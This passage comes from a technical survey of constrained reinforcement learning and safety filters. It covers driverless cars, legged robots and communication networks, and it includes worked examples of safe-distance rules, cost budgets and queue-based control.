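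RSS instead requires that the car never *cause* a collision. It defines what each driver owes the others and makes the car keep to its own side of the arrangement. The basic rule concerns following distance. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The front car may suddenly brake at up to b_max. During a response time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a, after which it brakes at b_min or harder. The minimum safe distance is then

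d = max( 0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) ).

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

For example, let both cars travel at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 s, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The safe distance is

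12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 m.

In the tailgating example, time to collision indicated no danger at a gap of 10 m, but RSS requires nearly six times that gap at the same speeds. If the gap becomes too short, for instance because another car cuts in, RSS requires the rear car to brake at b_min or harder after the response time. As long as the gap starts out safe and the front car brakes no harder than b_max, the rear car cannot run into it.

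The learner can remain free to choose when to overtake or merge, and RSS restricts only what the car may do. As with other filters, the guarantee comes from the rule, so it depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance in the example drops from 58 m to 16 m. On the slippery road that Jiang and colleagues used, no car can brake at more than about 3 m/s², so a rule that assumed 4 would be unsafe. Very cautious numbers also cause problems, because other drivers will keep moving into a gap of 58 m.

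The safe-distance rule of Yan and colleagues uses similar reasoning about braking. In tests, it prevented all collisions in ordinary traffic, but not all those that occurred when other cars forced their way in. Under RSS, many of those collisions would be the other driver's fault. Passengers can be hurt whoever is at fault, so designers still have reason to reduce collisions that the car did not cause.

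RSS can also supply the cost in a CMDP, and Fischer and colleagues suggest aligning their safety index with RSS. A cost for every step spent closer than the RSS distance would penalise tailgating and adapt to speed, but the rule would still need separate enforcement to hold at every step.

### Self-play with a collision penalty

Some of the strongest results in simulated driving have come from training with a collision penalty in the reward rather than a cost budget or a rule. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a single policy to control all the vehicles in a simulator, so that it learned by driving among copies of itself. The reward combines this penalty with terms for goals such as reaching the destination and staying on the road. The weights vary from one simulated driver to another, and the policy receives them as inputs,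 so the same network can drive cautiously or aggressively.

The policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving and no human driving data. It achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. At an average speed of 20 miles per hour, assumed here only for comparison, that is one incident in about 3 million miles.

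The constrained studies used much less experience than the self-play study. Yan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps of an eighth of a second, or about 17 hours, during which a car limited to 10 m/s could cover at most 625 km. The self-play result is good evidence that a penalty can produce very safe simulated driving when the learner has enough varied experience, but not that penalties work better than constraints, because nobody trained a constrained policy on the same scale.

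### Simulated failures and crashes per mile

Published crash rates for real cars are usually given per million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo compared the company's cars with human drivers. In data up to October 2023, Waymo's cars were in 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.85 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a reported injury, the rates were 0.41 for Waymo's cars and 2.78 for human drivers.

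The failure rates in the constrained studies are far higher than human crash rates. In the light-traffic test by Fischer and colleagues, the combined system drove for an average of 357 steps per episode at 24.6 m/s. If each step lasted one second, 1,000 episodes would cover about 5,500 miles. The 215 failures in that distance correspond to about 39,000 per million miles, roughly 8,000 times the human rate of police-reported crashes. Shorter steps would make the rate higher. In the study by Keswani and Bhattacharyya, the Waymo scenarios averaged about 130 m and the vehicle left the road in 9 per cent of them, or about once per mile.

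These ratios exaggerate the difference in skill, because simulators count every contact and road exit, including many that would never reach a police report, and researchers often choose difficult situations. A perfect score is also hard to interpret when the test covers little driving. Yan and colleagues report no collisions in ordinary traffic on the three-lane road, in 1,000 episodes of at most 40 seconds each. At the average speed of 7.3 m/s, the episodes cover about 180 miles. By the rule of three, this result supports only a claim that the rate is below about 16,000 collisions per million miles.

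Regulators set their requirements in other terms. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021 for automated lane keeping, states that the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For some situations it says what "preventable" means. When a slower car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is more than

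v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 m/s, this comes to about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 m. The requirement applies to every such event. A policy that met a budget of one collision in a thousand cut-ins would still break it.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indication of acceptable risk. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle meets this rate, from driving data alone, would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than 3,400 years of continuous driving. In practice, the evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and analysis of the design as well as road driving.

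Among these studies, the work of Jiang and colleagues has come closest to use on the road. They installed their trained policy in a production car and drove it at about 15 m/s towards an obstacle on a slippery test site, with electronic stability control switched off. They also tested the same car with a conventional planner and MPC. Both avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy did so more smoothly, with a peak steering angle of 5.0 degrees instead of 11.3 and a peak rotation rate of 15.5 degrees per second instead of 32.1. The comparison covers one manoeuvre around a stationary obstacle, with no other traffic.

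The other four studies were entirely in simulation. Yan and colleagues also gave their controller the exact positions of nearby vehicles from the simulator, which a real car would have to estimate with its sensors. Companies that operate driverless cars on public roads publish little about how they train their planners, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them use cost budgets. Waymo's crash record therefore shows what a complete driverless system can achieve, but is not evidence for or against constrained learning.

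## Mobile robots

Some of a mobile robot's constraints protect the people and objects around it. Others protect the robot itself by limiting its joint angles, joint speeds, motor torques and body tilt. A walking robot may slightly exceed its joint limits many times a minute without harm, so a cost budget, which limits violations on average, can suit these limits. It does not suit collisions with people, which are rare but unacceptable even at a low average rate.

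### What a cost budget permits

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) set limits for six four-legged robots and a two-legged one, each with 12 controlled joints. Averaged over all steps, no more than 2.5 per cent of a robot's joints could be outside their permitted range of angles. One joint could therefore be out of range 30 per cent of the time if the other eleven never were. Similarly, parts of the body other than the feet could touch something in no more than 2.5 per cent of steps, an average of 2.5 steps a second at 100 decisions a second.

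A constraint that allows 90 seconds of contact in every hour may be acceptable when the contact is a robot's shin scraping a stair. If the constraint applied to contact with people, the same limit would allow the robot to press against someone for 90 seconds in every hour.

Even when a limit protects only the robot itself, a budget for exceeding it is suitable only if the limit is below the point of damage. A budget can control how often a joint runs at torques that would slowly overheat it, but at every step the torque must stay below the level that would strip the joint's gears.

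### Fewer rewards to tune

Engineers usually train walking robots with many reward terms, often ten or more. Finding the right weights for them often takes several months, according to Kim and colleagues. They kept only three terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly, and expressed the other requirements as 11 constraints.

Six of these constraints limit how often something happens, such as a joint exceeding its rated speed or a foot touching the ground at the wrong moment. Kim and colleagues call them probabilistic constraints, but each one limits the expected share of steps in violation, not the probability that a violation ever happens. In CMDP terms, they are therefore cumulative constraints. The other five limit averages, such as the speed at which a foot slips. Most of the limits have physical units, so an engineer who wants the robot to lift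 its feet by 10 cm can enter 0.1 metres. The joint speed and torque limits come from the robot's description file.

To handle so many budgets at once, Kim and colleagues adapted an algorithm called Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), which has no multiplier to adjust. It maximises

J(π) + (1/t) Σₖ log( dₖ − Cₖ(π) ),

where Cₖ is the expected cost for constraint k, dₖ is its budget and t is a fixed number. As a cost approaches its budget, the logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy back. Halving the remaining margin doubles the push, while a cost far below its budget has almost no effect.

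The logarithm is undefined when a cost exceeds its budget, which may well happen with an untrained policy. Kim and colleagues therefore temporarily raise the budget to just above the current cost. For example, if the budget is 0.025 and the cost is 0.2, the temporary budget is 0.2005. Because the cost is so close to this limit, the logarithmic term pushes it down very strongly. The temporary budget falls with the cost until it reaches the original budget.

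In a simple example, constraints reduced the tuning needed to correct a simulated robot's gait. The robot could already walk forward, but it scraped its body, slipped and did not follow the intended trotting rhythm. Fixing these faults with extra reward terms took nine rounds of training, whereas constraints took three, one for each fault. In one of the nine rounds, a higher weight on body contact reduced the contact by about 90%, but the engineers still found it too frequent, and the average slip rose from 0.96 to 2.10 m/s. In another, a higher weight on slipping reduced the slip to 0.05 m/s, but the robot then earned less reward for its speed.

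This comparison probably overstates the benefit of constraints, because the engineers started with low weights and mostly raised them a hundredfold at a time. Some limits in the full system also needed adjustment, and Kim and colleagues set two of them from training logs. The advantage was clearer when they applied controller settings tuned for the robot Raibo to ANYmal C, which weighs twice as much. The constrained version followed commands about as well as before, while a version with 12 reward terms and no constraints became much worse.

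Kim and colleagues also compared IPO with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and P3O. Each added constraint slowed CPO's updates but hardly affected the speed of the other two. P3O ignores a cost once it is within the budget, and its policy ended up right at several of the limits. IPO's policy stayed further within the limits and earned slightly more reward, but its performance depended on its settings. With t ten times larger, unwanted body movement averaged 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. In another comparison from the same year, *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues found that training with physical constraints reduced operating errors on real robots.

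Kim and colleagues trained their controllers entirely in simulation, then ran them on two real four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, without further training. In about 25 minutes of outdoor recordings from Raibo, joint angles were out of range in 0.7 per cent of readings, joint speeds in 0.1 per cent and torques in 0.2 per cent, all well within the budget of 2.5 per cent. But if the robot recorded its joints at every decision, about 12,600 joint-angle readings were out of range. Kim and colleagues could not check the other eight constraints with the robot's sensors.

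### Taking away future reward

Most constrained algorithms need a separate estimate of future cost for every constraint. A method called Constraints as Terminations avoids this by reducing the robot's reward after a violation. In *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2025) used it for a four-legged robot with a six-joint arm, intended for the Moon, where communication delays rule out direct supervision and a failure may be irrecoverable.

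At each step, the method calculates

δ = max over i of [ pᵢ × min( 1, excessᵢ / worstᵢ ) ].

Here excessᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, worstᵢ is a running average of the largest excesses in recent training, and pᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The robot loses a share δ of its reward for this step and all later ones.

Suppose that p is 0.5 and the robot exceeds a torque limit by 5 newton-metres. If the worst recent excess was 20, it loses 12.5 per cent of its present and future reward. Once training has reduced the worst excess to 5, it loses 50 per cent for the same violation. Since the loss is a share of the reward, multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the trade-off unchanged, which would not be true of a fixed penalty. The rewards have to be positive, however, because the robot would benefit from losing negative ones. The method also sets no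 cap on violations, because the robot can still benefit from a violation that earns more reward than it forfeits.

The lunar robot's constraints covered collisions, torque, joint speed, power use and body tilt. It learned on rough simulated ground in lunar gravity, about a sixth of Earth's. On average, the end of its arm came within 4 cm of the target position and 8.1 degrees of the target orientation. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues report that the robot consistently satisfied its constraints. Whether it would do so on the Moon depends on how closely the simulated ground resembles loose lunar soil.

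### The gap between simulator and robot

A policy that meets its budget in simulation may exceed it on a real robot, where the transition probabilities differ because motors wear, sensors lag and floors vary. Even a small difference can be enough. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the robot moves in a way the simulator cannot reproduce, and that in the worst case it violates its limit from then on. With γ = 0.99, this could add about 0.09 to the discounted share of steps in violation. A policy that just met a budget of 0.025 in simulation could therefore reach about 0.115 on the real robot.

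Engineers try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality by varying the simulated conditions during training. Kim and colleagues varied conditions including ground friction, motor friction, sensor noise and delays. But the budget then applies to the average constraint cost over the simulated conditions. If a tenth of the floors are icy, and the cost is 0.2 on ice and 0.005 elsewhere, the average is 0.0245, which is within a budget of 0.025. A robot that works only on the icy floors of a cold store would have a cost of eight times the budget.

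*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou et al., 2026) compares a walking policy's torque violations in simulation and on the real Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints. The policy, trained in simulation with Constraints as Terminations, exceeded torque limits 3.14 times a second in simulation and 8.97 times a second on the real robot. The manufacturer's model of the robot was wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the researchers could correct it only approximately.

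They then added a safety filter, Acc-CBF-QP, without retraining the policy. The filter uses control barrier functions to convert limits on joint angle, joint speed and collisions between body parts into limits on acceleration, and it also limits torque. For a joint that approaches its maximum angle, one version of the rule is

acceleration ≤ −λ × speed + (λ²/4) × remaining angle,

where the designer chooses λ. With λ = 20, a joint that turns at 0.5 radians per second may not speed up once it is 0.1 radians from its limit. At 0.05 radians, it must slow down by at least 5 rad/s².

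This calculation relies on the model of the robot, and Muraccioli and colleagues show how model errors weaken the guarantee. If errors can change a joint's acceleration by up to e, its speed can exceed the limit by up to e/λ. With e = 10 rad/s² and λ = 20, the maximum excess is 0.5 rad/s.

They tested two versions of the filter, one that keeps the torques close to those the policy requested and one that keeps the resulting accelerations close. Each test on the real robot lasted about a minute.

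| Violations per second on the real robot (in simulation) | Policy alone | Filter, matching torque | Filter, matching acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.02 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Joint speed | 1.05 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 1.32 (0) |
| Torque | 8.97 (3.14) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Collisions between body parts | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The total fell by 92 per cent with the better version, but almost all the improvement was in torque. Simply capping the commanded torque should achieve much the same, but the researchers tried that only in simulation. Joint speed, where the model error matters, improved slightly with one version and worsened with the other, though a minute of walking is too short to tell these results apart with confidence.

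None of the filter's limits prevented falls. In 200 simulated trials at high commanded speeds, the policy alone lasted a median of 2.6 seconds before it broke a joint limit or two body parts collided. With either version of the filter, the robot broke no limits but fell every time, after a median of about 3 seconds. On uneven ground, the filter sometimes found no action that met all its limits. It then had to damp the joints' motion or return to the policy's own commands with capped torque, and neither fallback carries the guarantee.

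Another option is to use the filter only during training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a filter corrected the actions of a simulated humanoid while it learned, and additional rewards encouraged safe actions. The real robot then climbed stairs without a filter. Removing the filter saves computation on the robot, but leaves nothing to correct an unsafe action if the real stairs differ from the simulated ones.

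### Avoiding obstacles at speed

A robot that moves fast among obstacles must avoid collisions as well as stay within its joint limits. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast policy for a four-legged robot with a recovery policy. When a neural network predicts that the fast policy will cause a collision, the recovery policy moves the robot at a safer speed and turning rate until the danger has passed.

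*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal) points out that the network's predictions apply to only one fast policy, so engineers have to retrain the network whenever that policy changes. The paper also points out that the system cannot detect that the floor has become slippery.

The safety filter by Lin and colleagues is based on reachability analysis and works with any controller that accepts a forward speed and a turning rate. Because a walking robot has too many joints for an exact reachability calculation, they model only its position and heading, and treat any difference between this model and the legs' actual motion as a disturbance that always pushes in the worst direction. They calculated safety values for 1,000 simulated rooms with round obstacles, then trained a neural network to predict these values from a laser scan.

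Because the network sometimes overestimates safety, the filter subtracts a margin of 0.49 m from its estimates. In held-out rooms, the overestimate exceeded this margin in at most 1 per cent of cases. Reducing that share to 0.1 per cent would have required a margin of 0.99 m, which would keep the robot out of many narrow passages.

The filter measures the disturbance by comparing the robot's current position with the position the simple model would have predicted two seconds earlier. If the robot slides further than predicted, the filter raises its estimate of the disturbance and starts to intervene sooner.

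Lin and colleagues tested the filter on a real Unitree Go1 robot in a maze, using five controllers. With each controller, the robot made ten runs on a normal floor and ten with an oil-soaked sheet in front of the first obstacle. Without a filter, the robot collided in 31 of 50 runs on the normal floor and 48 of 50 on the slippery one. With the filter, it collided in 1 run on the normal floor and 9 on the slippery one.

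The remaining collisions are possible because the filter's guarantee depends on the size of the disturbance and the accuracy of the network. A robot that steps onto oil at 1 m/s can travel two metres before the measurements come entirely from the slippery floor. The network may also be inaccurate for obstacles unlike the round ones it was trained on. In narrow corridors, the filter was so conservative that Lin and colleagues removed the 0.49 m margin and ignored laser readings from the sides and rear.

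Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Nav*, built the safety filter into the policy's neural network. Their barrier function combines 41 laser distances into a single safety margin, and the network sets how quickly that margin may shrink. After a collision in training, the simulator sometimes resets the robot to just before the impact so that it can practise avoiding it. Training took tens of minutes on one graphics processor.

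The filter does not fully enforce the barrier condition. When walls on both sides of the robot require opposite corrections, the standard formula can produce enormous ones. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding a constant to the denominator, which also weakens corrections elsewhere. They set the constant to 1, so a robot heading straight for a flat wall receives only half the correction it needs. If the proposed speed is 1.0 m/s and the condition allows 0.4 m/s, the filter reduces the speed only to 0.7 m/s. They say that the filter cannot guarantee zero collisions, but they attribute this to sensor noise and the time between control steps.

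A Unitree Go2 robot ran ten trials in each of four real environments: a cluttered room, a room with a moving obstacle, an obstacle course and a winding track. The experiments also included three other systems: Agile But Safe, the filter by Lin and colleagues, and the manufacturer's navigation system, which first builds a map.

| System | Test | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile But Safe | Lin and colleagues, normal floor | 10 | 1 |
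| Agile But Safe | Lin and colleagues, slippery floor | 10 | 8 |
| Agile But Safe | Chen and colleagues | 40 | 18 |
| Filter by Lin and colleagues | Their own test, normal floor | 50 | 1 |
| Filter by Lin and colleagues | Their own test, slippery floor | 50 | 9 |
| Filter by Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | 40 | 15 |
| SEA-Nav | Chen and colleagues | 40 | 5 |
| Manufacturer's navigation | Chen and colleagues | 40 | 4 |

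All three research systems learned in simulation, and each either did best in its own designers' tests or, in the studies covered here, was tested only by competitors. Robots using the filter by Lin and colleagues collided in every run on the obstacle course built by Chen and colleagues, and these runs account for 10 of the filter's 15 collisions in Chen and colleagues' tests. A low collision rate in one laboratory's maze is therefore weak evidence that a system will avoid collisions in another building.

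SEA-Nav's main advantage over the manufacturer's system was speed. It averaged 1.2 to 1.6 m/s, while the manufacturer's system averaged 0.3 to 0.5 m/s and had a similar number of collisions. All four of the manufacturer's system's collisions involved the moving obstacle. SEA-Nav did worse on the real robot than in simulation, where it collided in 5 per cent of runs even in the hardest rooms. A run could count as a success despite a collision. In the cluttered room, for example, SEA-Nav reached its goal in all ten runs but hit something in one.

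### Learning on the real robot

Training on the real robot removes the gap between simulator and robot, but mistakes early in training can then cause damage. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), researchers at Google and their collaborators used a recovery policy to reduce this damage. A learning policy controls a four-legged robot until its body drops too low or tilts too far, and the recovery policy then takes over and steadies it. The learning policy regains control only when an approximate model of the robot predicts that the states that follow would be safe.

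The robot practised three tasks: walking efficiently, walking with its feet close together, and balancing on two legs. It fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes on the real hardware, and its energy efficiency in the first task improved by 34 per cent. In simulation, the method led to about half as many falls as the comparison methods.

A few falls are acceptable for a small robot in a laboratory, because it can get up and continue. However, the recovery policy protects only against the danger its designers described. A robot can keep its balance and still walk into someone, so learning among people would need a separate safeguard.

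### Protective stops and speed limits

Factories and warehouses already use mobile robots around people, whose safety does not depend on a learned policy. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop before its rigid parts hit them. Trucks usually detect people with laser scanners, which engineers test with two cylinders that represent parts of the body, one lying down and 20 cm in diameter, the other upright and 7 cm in diameter.

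This is a simple safety filter whose fallback is to brake. The zone that the scanner watches in front of the truck must be longer than the stopping distance. If a truck reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs about 1.4 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, but only 0.11 m from 0.3 m/s. The standard limits the truck to 0.3 m/s in some situations where it has to switch off its detection, for example to drive up to a load. The truck can still hit a person who steps into the zone closer than the stopping distance, which is one reason to limit speed near doorways and corners.

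The standard also requires the detection system's reliability to reach performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This figure covers failures of the safety equipment and is not a collision rate. Engineers support it with backup circuits, automatic self-checks and the known failure rates of components, because demonstrating it by operation alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure. The SEA-Nav trials, by comparison, consisted of 40 short runs, five of which included a collision.

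Stopping is a less reliable fallback for legged robots than for wheeled ones. A wheeled truck is stable when its brakes lock, and a four-legged robot can usually stand still, but a humanoid that stops mid-stride may fall on the person it was trying to avoid. Its safe response may be to take another step, which requires a working controller and a good model of the robot.

On a wheeled robot, the scanner and brakes can override any policy, so engineers can use a learned policy without relying on it to protect people. They may still want to train it to avoid unnecessary stops, since each one delays the work and may shift the robot's load. A cost budget is a suitable way to limit these stops, as well as the interventions of other safety filters.

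## Communication networks

Altman developed the theory of CMDPs for communication networks, where most service guarantees are averages, such as the share of packets that arrive on time. The main exception is link capacity, which is a limit at every moment. Recent systems therefore enforce capacity separately and use constraints on averages for the service guarantees.

### A link that is fast enough on average

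Suppose a link can carry 10 packets per time slot, and either 4 or 12 new packets arrive in each slot, with equal chance. The average is 8, which satisfies a constraint of at most 10 per slot on average. But in half of the slots 12 packets arrive, and at least 2 have to wait.

If the average constraint were the only limit in the model, a policy could send all 12 packets at once in a busy slot, and the model would predict no waiting at all. A correct model restricts the action in every slot:

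packets sent in slot t ≤ min( 10, packets waiting in slot t ).

If the link always sends as many packets as it can, the queue grows by 2 in a busy slot and shrinks by up to 6 in a quiet one. In the long run, the queue still holds packets at the end of 54 per cent of slots. The average number remaining is 2.4, and about 5 per cent of slots end with 10 or more.

How much this matters depends on how long a packet can wait. If each packet must leave in the slot in which it arrives, the link loses 2 of the 12 packets in every busy slot, or 12.5 per cent of all traffic, and no policy could deliver 90 per cent of packets on time. If packets can wait one more slot and the link sends the oldest first, the loss falls to about 0.4 per cent. The average load is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to determine whether packets meet their deadlines.

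### On-time delivery at the lowest cost

Aygün and colleagues extend this problem to a network of many links, where each packet has a limited lifetime. The operator can switch on *resource blocks*, such as slices of time and radio frequency, on each link. Every block carries a certain number of packets per slot and has a running cost, such as power. The controller minimises this running cost, which replaces the reward and is not a cost in the CMDP sense.

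Write x for the number of blocks in use on a link, e for the running cost of a block, C for the packets it can carry and X for the number of blocks available. The problem is to

minimise:  the long-run average of e·x, added up over all links,

subject to:  on-time deliveries per slot ≥ δ × arrivals per slot, on average, for each traffic stream;

packets sent on a link ≤ C·x and x ≤ X, in every slot.

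The first constraint is the CMDP constraint, and δ is the share of packets that must arrive on time. The other two define the allowed actions. A node also cannot send packets it doesn't have, and it may drop packets early if they are unlikely to arrive on time.

The state records how many packets wait at each node, grouped by stream and remaining lifetime. A packet's remaining lifetime falls by one each time slot, and the network discards the packet when its lifetime reaches zero.

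The controller learns by the primal-dual method. In each slot its reward is

−(running cost) + λ × ( on-time deliveries − δ × average arrivals ),

added up over the streams, each with its own λ. The multiplier therefore acts as a payment for each packet that arrives on time. After each round of training, it changes according to

λ ← max( 0, λ − η × ( on-time delivery rate − δ × arrival rate ) ).

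If 6 packets arrive per slot and δ is 0.7, the target is 4.2 on-time deliveries per slot. The reward for on-time deliveries rises if a policy delivers 3.8 and falls if it delivers 4.5. Implementations should use this rule instead of the paper's pseudocode, which has a plus sign before η and would raise the reward when deliveries were already above the target.

Several neural networks route and schedule the packets. A central routing agent assigns each new packet to a path. At each node, a scheduling agent decides what share of the packets on each path to send, hold or drop. The scheduling agents observe only the length of the queue for each path, and a fixed rule then picks the packets with the least time left. Because these agents choose a share of each queue, they can choose to send more packets than a link can carry. If 30 packets are waiting and an agent chooses to send half, but the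 link can carry only 10, five of the 15 are held back.

Aygün and colleagues tested the method in a simulated network in which two devices send data to a central cloud through two edge servers. Each link could carry 10 packets per slot. The packets had lifetimes of 6 and 4 slots, and the targets were to deliver 70 and 60 per cent of them on time. Training took 30,000 episodes of 20 slots each, and the test used the best policy saved during training.

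They compared the learned policy with two established methods. *Backpressure* sends packets towards neighbours with shorter queues, and *universal max-weight* (UMW) gives each packet a loop-free route when it enters the network. When traffic was light, all three met the targets, and the learned policy had the lowest running cost. At 10 packets per slot from each device, backpressure missed the target for the first stream. UMW met both targets at a lower cost than backpressure, and the learned policy met them at a much lower cost than UMW. The paper shows the costs only in charts.

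Part of the saving probably comes from the low targets. Backpressure and UMW are designed to deliver as much traffic as possible, while the learned policy can stop at 70 per cent. With 6 arrivals per slot, delivering 4.2 instead of 6 could save up to 30 per cent of the transmissions without better routing. The targets are also far too low for remote surgery and automated driving, the paper's motivating applications. A comparison at 99.9 per cent would be more relevant to them.

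### Queue lengths as prices

Long before engineers trained neural networks to control communication networks, they used queue lengths as weights when choosing control actions. One widely used version, Michael Neely's *drift-plus-penalty* method, needs no training and no knowledge of the traffic probabilities.

Imagine a transmitter that can send 10 packets in a slot. This takes 1 unit of energy when the channel is good and 3 when it is poor. The transmitter has to keep its queue from growing without limit while using as little energy as possible. With a queue of length Q and a number V that the designer chooses, the rule is to transmit if

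10 × Q > V × energy.

With V = 100, the transmitter uses a good channel when more than 10 packets are waiting, but a poor one only when more than 30 are. Dividing both sides by V shows that each packet sent is worth Q/V units of energy. This ratio is the transmitter's Lagrange multiplier and, like λ in primal-dual learning, rises as packets accumulate and falls as they leave. Raising V to 200 doubles the thresholds to 20 and 60 packets. This saves energy because the transmitter waits longer for a good channel, but it leaves more packets waiting.

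The same idea works for limits that involve no real queue. If a cost c must average at most d, the controller keeps a counter called a *virtual queue*:

Z ← max( 0, Z + c − d ).

In each slot, the controller chooses the action that minimises V × (running cost) + Z × c. If c has recently been above its limit, Z is large and the controller avoids actions with a high c. Apart from the scale, Z is updated in the same way as the multiplier in primal-dual learning, but once per slot instead of once per round of training.

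The virtual queue Z also bounds how far the average cost can exceed the limit d. Z rises by at least c − d in every slot, so if it starts at zero, the average cost over T slots exceeds d by at most Z's final value divided by T. If Z is 500 after 100,000 slots, the average is at most 0.005 above the limit. Under standard assumptions, the average running cost is within an amount proportional to 1/V of the lowest possible, while the queues grow in proportion to V.

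### Why deadlines are harder

These methods rely on queue length to detect problems. If every packet must eventually arrive, a network that keeps its queues bounded is delivering its traffic. Aygün and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when packets expire, because expiry alone limits the queues. A node that receives 6 packets per slot, each with a lifetime of 4 slots, can deliver none of them and still have a stable queue of about 24 packets.

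Packet expiry also lowers the value assigned to sending a packet, because it shortens the queue even though the network is failing to deliver. A virtual queue that counts missed deadlines solves this part of the problem, since it grows each time a deadline is missed.

Drift-plus-penalty chooses each action by considering only the current slot. But a packet that has to cross three links yields no reward until it reaches its destination, and whether it arrives in time depends on queues further along the route. The controller has to predict these effects, and reinforcement learning is one way to do so. On a single link, a packet arrives as soon as the node sends it, so considering only the current slot can work well even with deadlines.

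### Dividing a mobile network into slices

Mobile operators can divide one physical network into several virtual ones, called *slices*, each for a particular application. A service-level agreement specifies the performance each slice will have. Operators want to meet these agreements while using as little radio spectrum, bandwidth and computing power as possible.

Liu, Choi and Han presented SafeSlicing, a system for this, in the 2021 conference paper *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks*. Its service agreements required an average delay of at most 0.6 seconds, and each slice had a multiplier for this limit. The slices together could never receive more than 80 per cent of any resource, because the operator reserved the rest for ordinary users.

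SafeSlicing enforces this second limit with a separate neural network, which converts each of the policy's proposals into an allocation within the limit. Liu and colleagues trained this *constraint network* first, on random proposals. Each resource had its own multiplier, which rose while the largest total in a sample was above 80 per cent. Another term in the training objective kept the allocations spread out.

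The constraint network converted random proposals totalling between about 20 and 260 per cent of a resource into totals spread fairly evenly between 18 and 80 per cent. This spread matters for learning. Clamping, the simplest correction, reduces any excessive total to exactly 80 per cent, which hides the differences between proposals, as some safety filters do. The policy achieved a shorter delay and used fewer resources with the constraint network than with clamping or a projection layer.

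However, a trained network can only be tested on samples, so testing cannot guarantee that it will always respect the limit. Scaling down all the requests by the same factor would guarantee this. For example, if the requests for three slices are 50, 40 and 30 per cent, multiplying each by two thirds reduces the total from 120 to 80 per cent. Scaling has the same drawback as clamping, but it could serve as a final check after the constraint network.

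The policy learned in a simulator for 200 episodes, then on a laboratory network for another 100. The laboratory network had three smartphones, one base station, a switch and a graphics processor for analysing video. The second stage was necessary because the simulator did not match the physical network. In an earlier test of the same policy on both, 90 per cent of delays were below 0.73 seconds in the simulator, but only 62 per cent were on the physical network.

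| After learning on the physical network | SafeSlicing | Learned multipliers only | Fixed penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use of resources | 34.3% | 42.8% | 47.1% |
| Average delay | 0.60 s | 0.70 s | 0.71 s |
| Violations of the 80% limit | 0% | 12.7% | 12.4% |

The comparison supports handling the resource limit separately, since the method with learned multipliers alone broke it about as often as the one with fixed penalties. But SafeSlicing's average delay was right at its limit, with a variation of 0.03 seconds, so some episodes probably exceeded 0.6 seconds. Liu and colleagues treat a 5 per cent deviation as acceptable under the agreement.

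Learning on an operator's network could also be slow. SafeSlicing makes one decision every 15 minutes, and an episode represents a day, so 100 episodes at that pace would take more than three months. During that time, real customers would experience the delays the policy was learning from.

SafeSlicing's laboratory network is the only physical network that any network controller described here ran on, and it is far smaller than an operator's. An earlier system, OnRL, learned on real networks to improve mobile video calls, but Liu and colleagues say it could not maintain the constraints that slicing requires.

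### Drones that warn each other by radio

Peng and colleagues simulate five drones that serve as flying base stations. Each tries to send as much data as possible to a ground station while broadcasting its position so that the others can avoid it. The drones must stay 30 metres apart, keep a minimum battery charge and deliver all their warning messages.

The learning algorithm, Safe-Deep Q-Learning, uses multipliers for cumulative limits and adds a quadratic penalty for limits that apply at every step. A fixed safety shield beneath the algorithm makes a drone hover and reduces its transmission power if its next move would bring it too close to another drone or use too much energy.

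| Test over 100 episodes | No constraints | Lagrangian baseline | Safe-Deep Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the minimum distance | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Warning messages delivered | 54% | 90% | 100% |
| Data rate to the ground | 65 Mbps | 65 Mbps | 50 Mbps |

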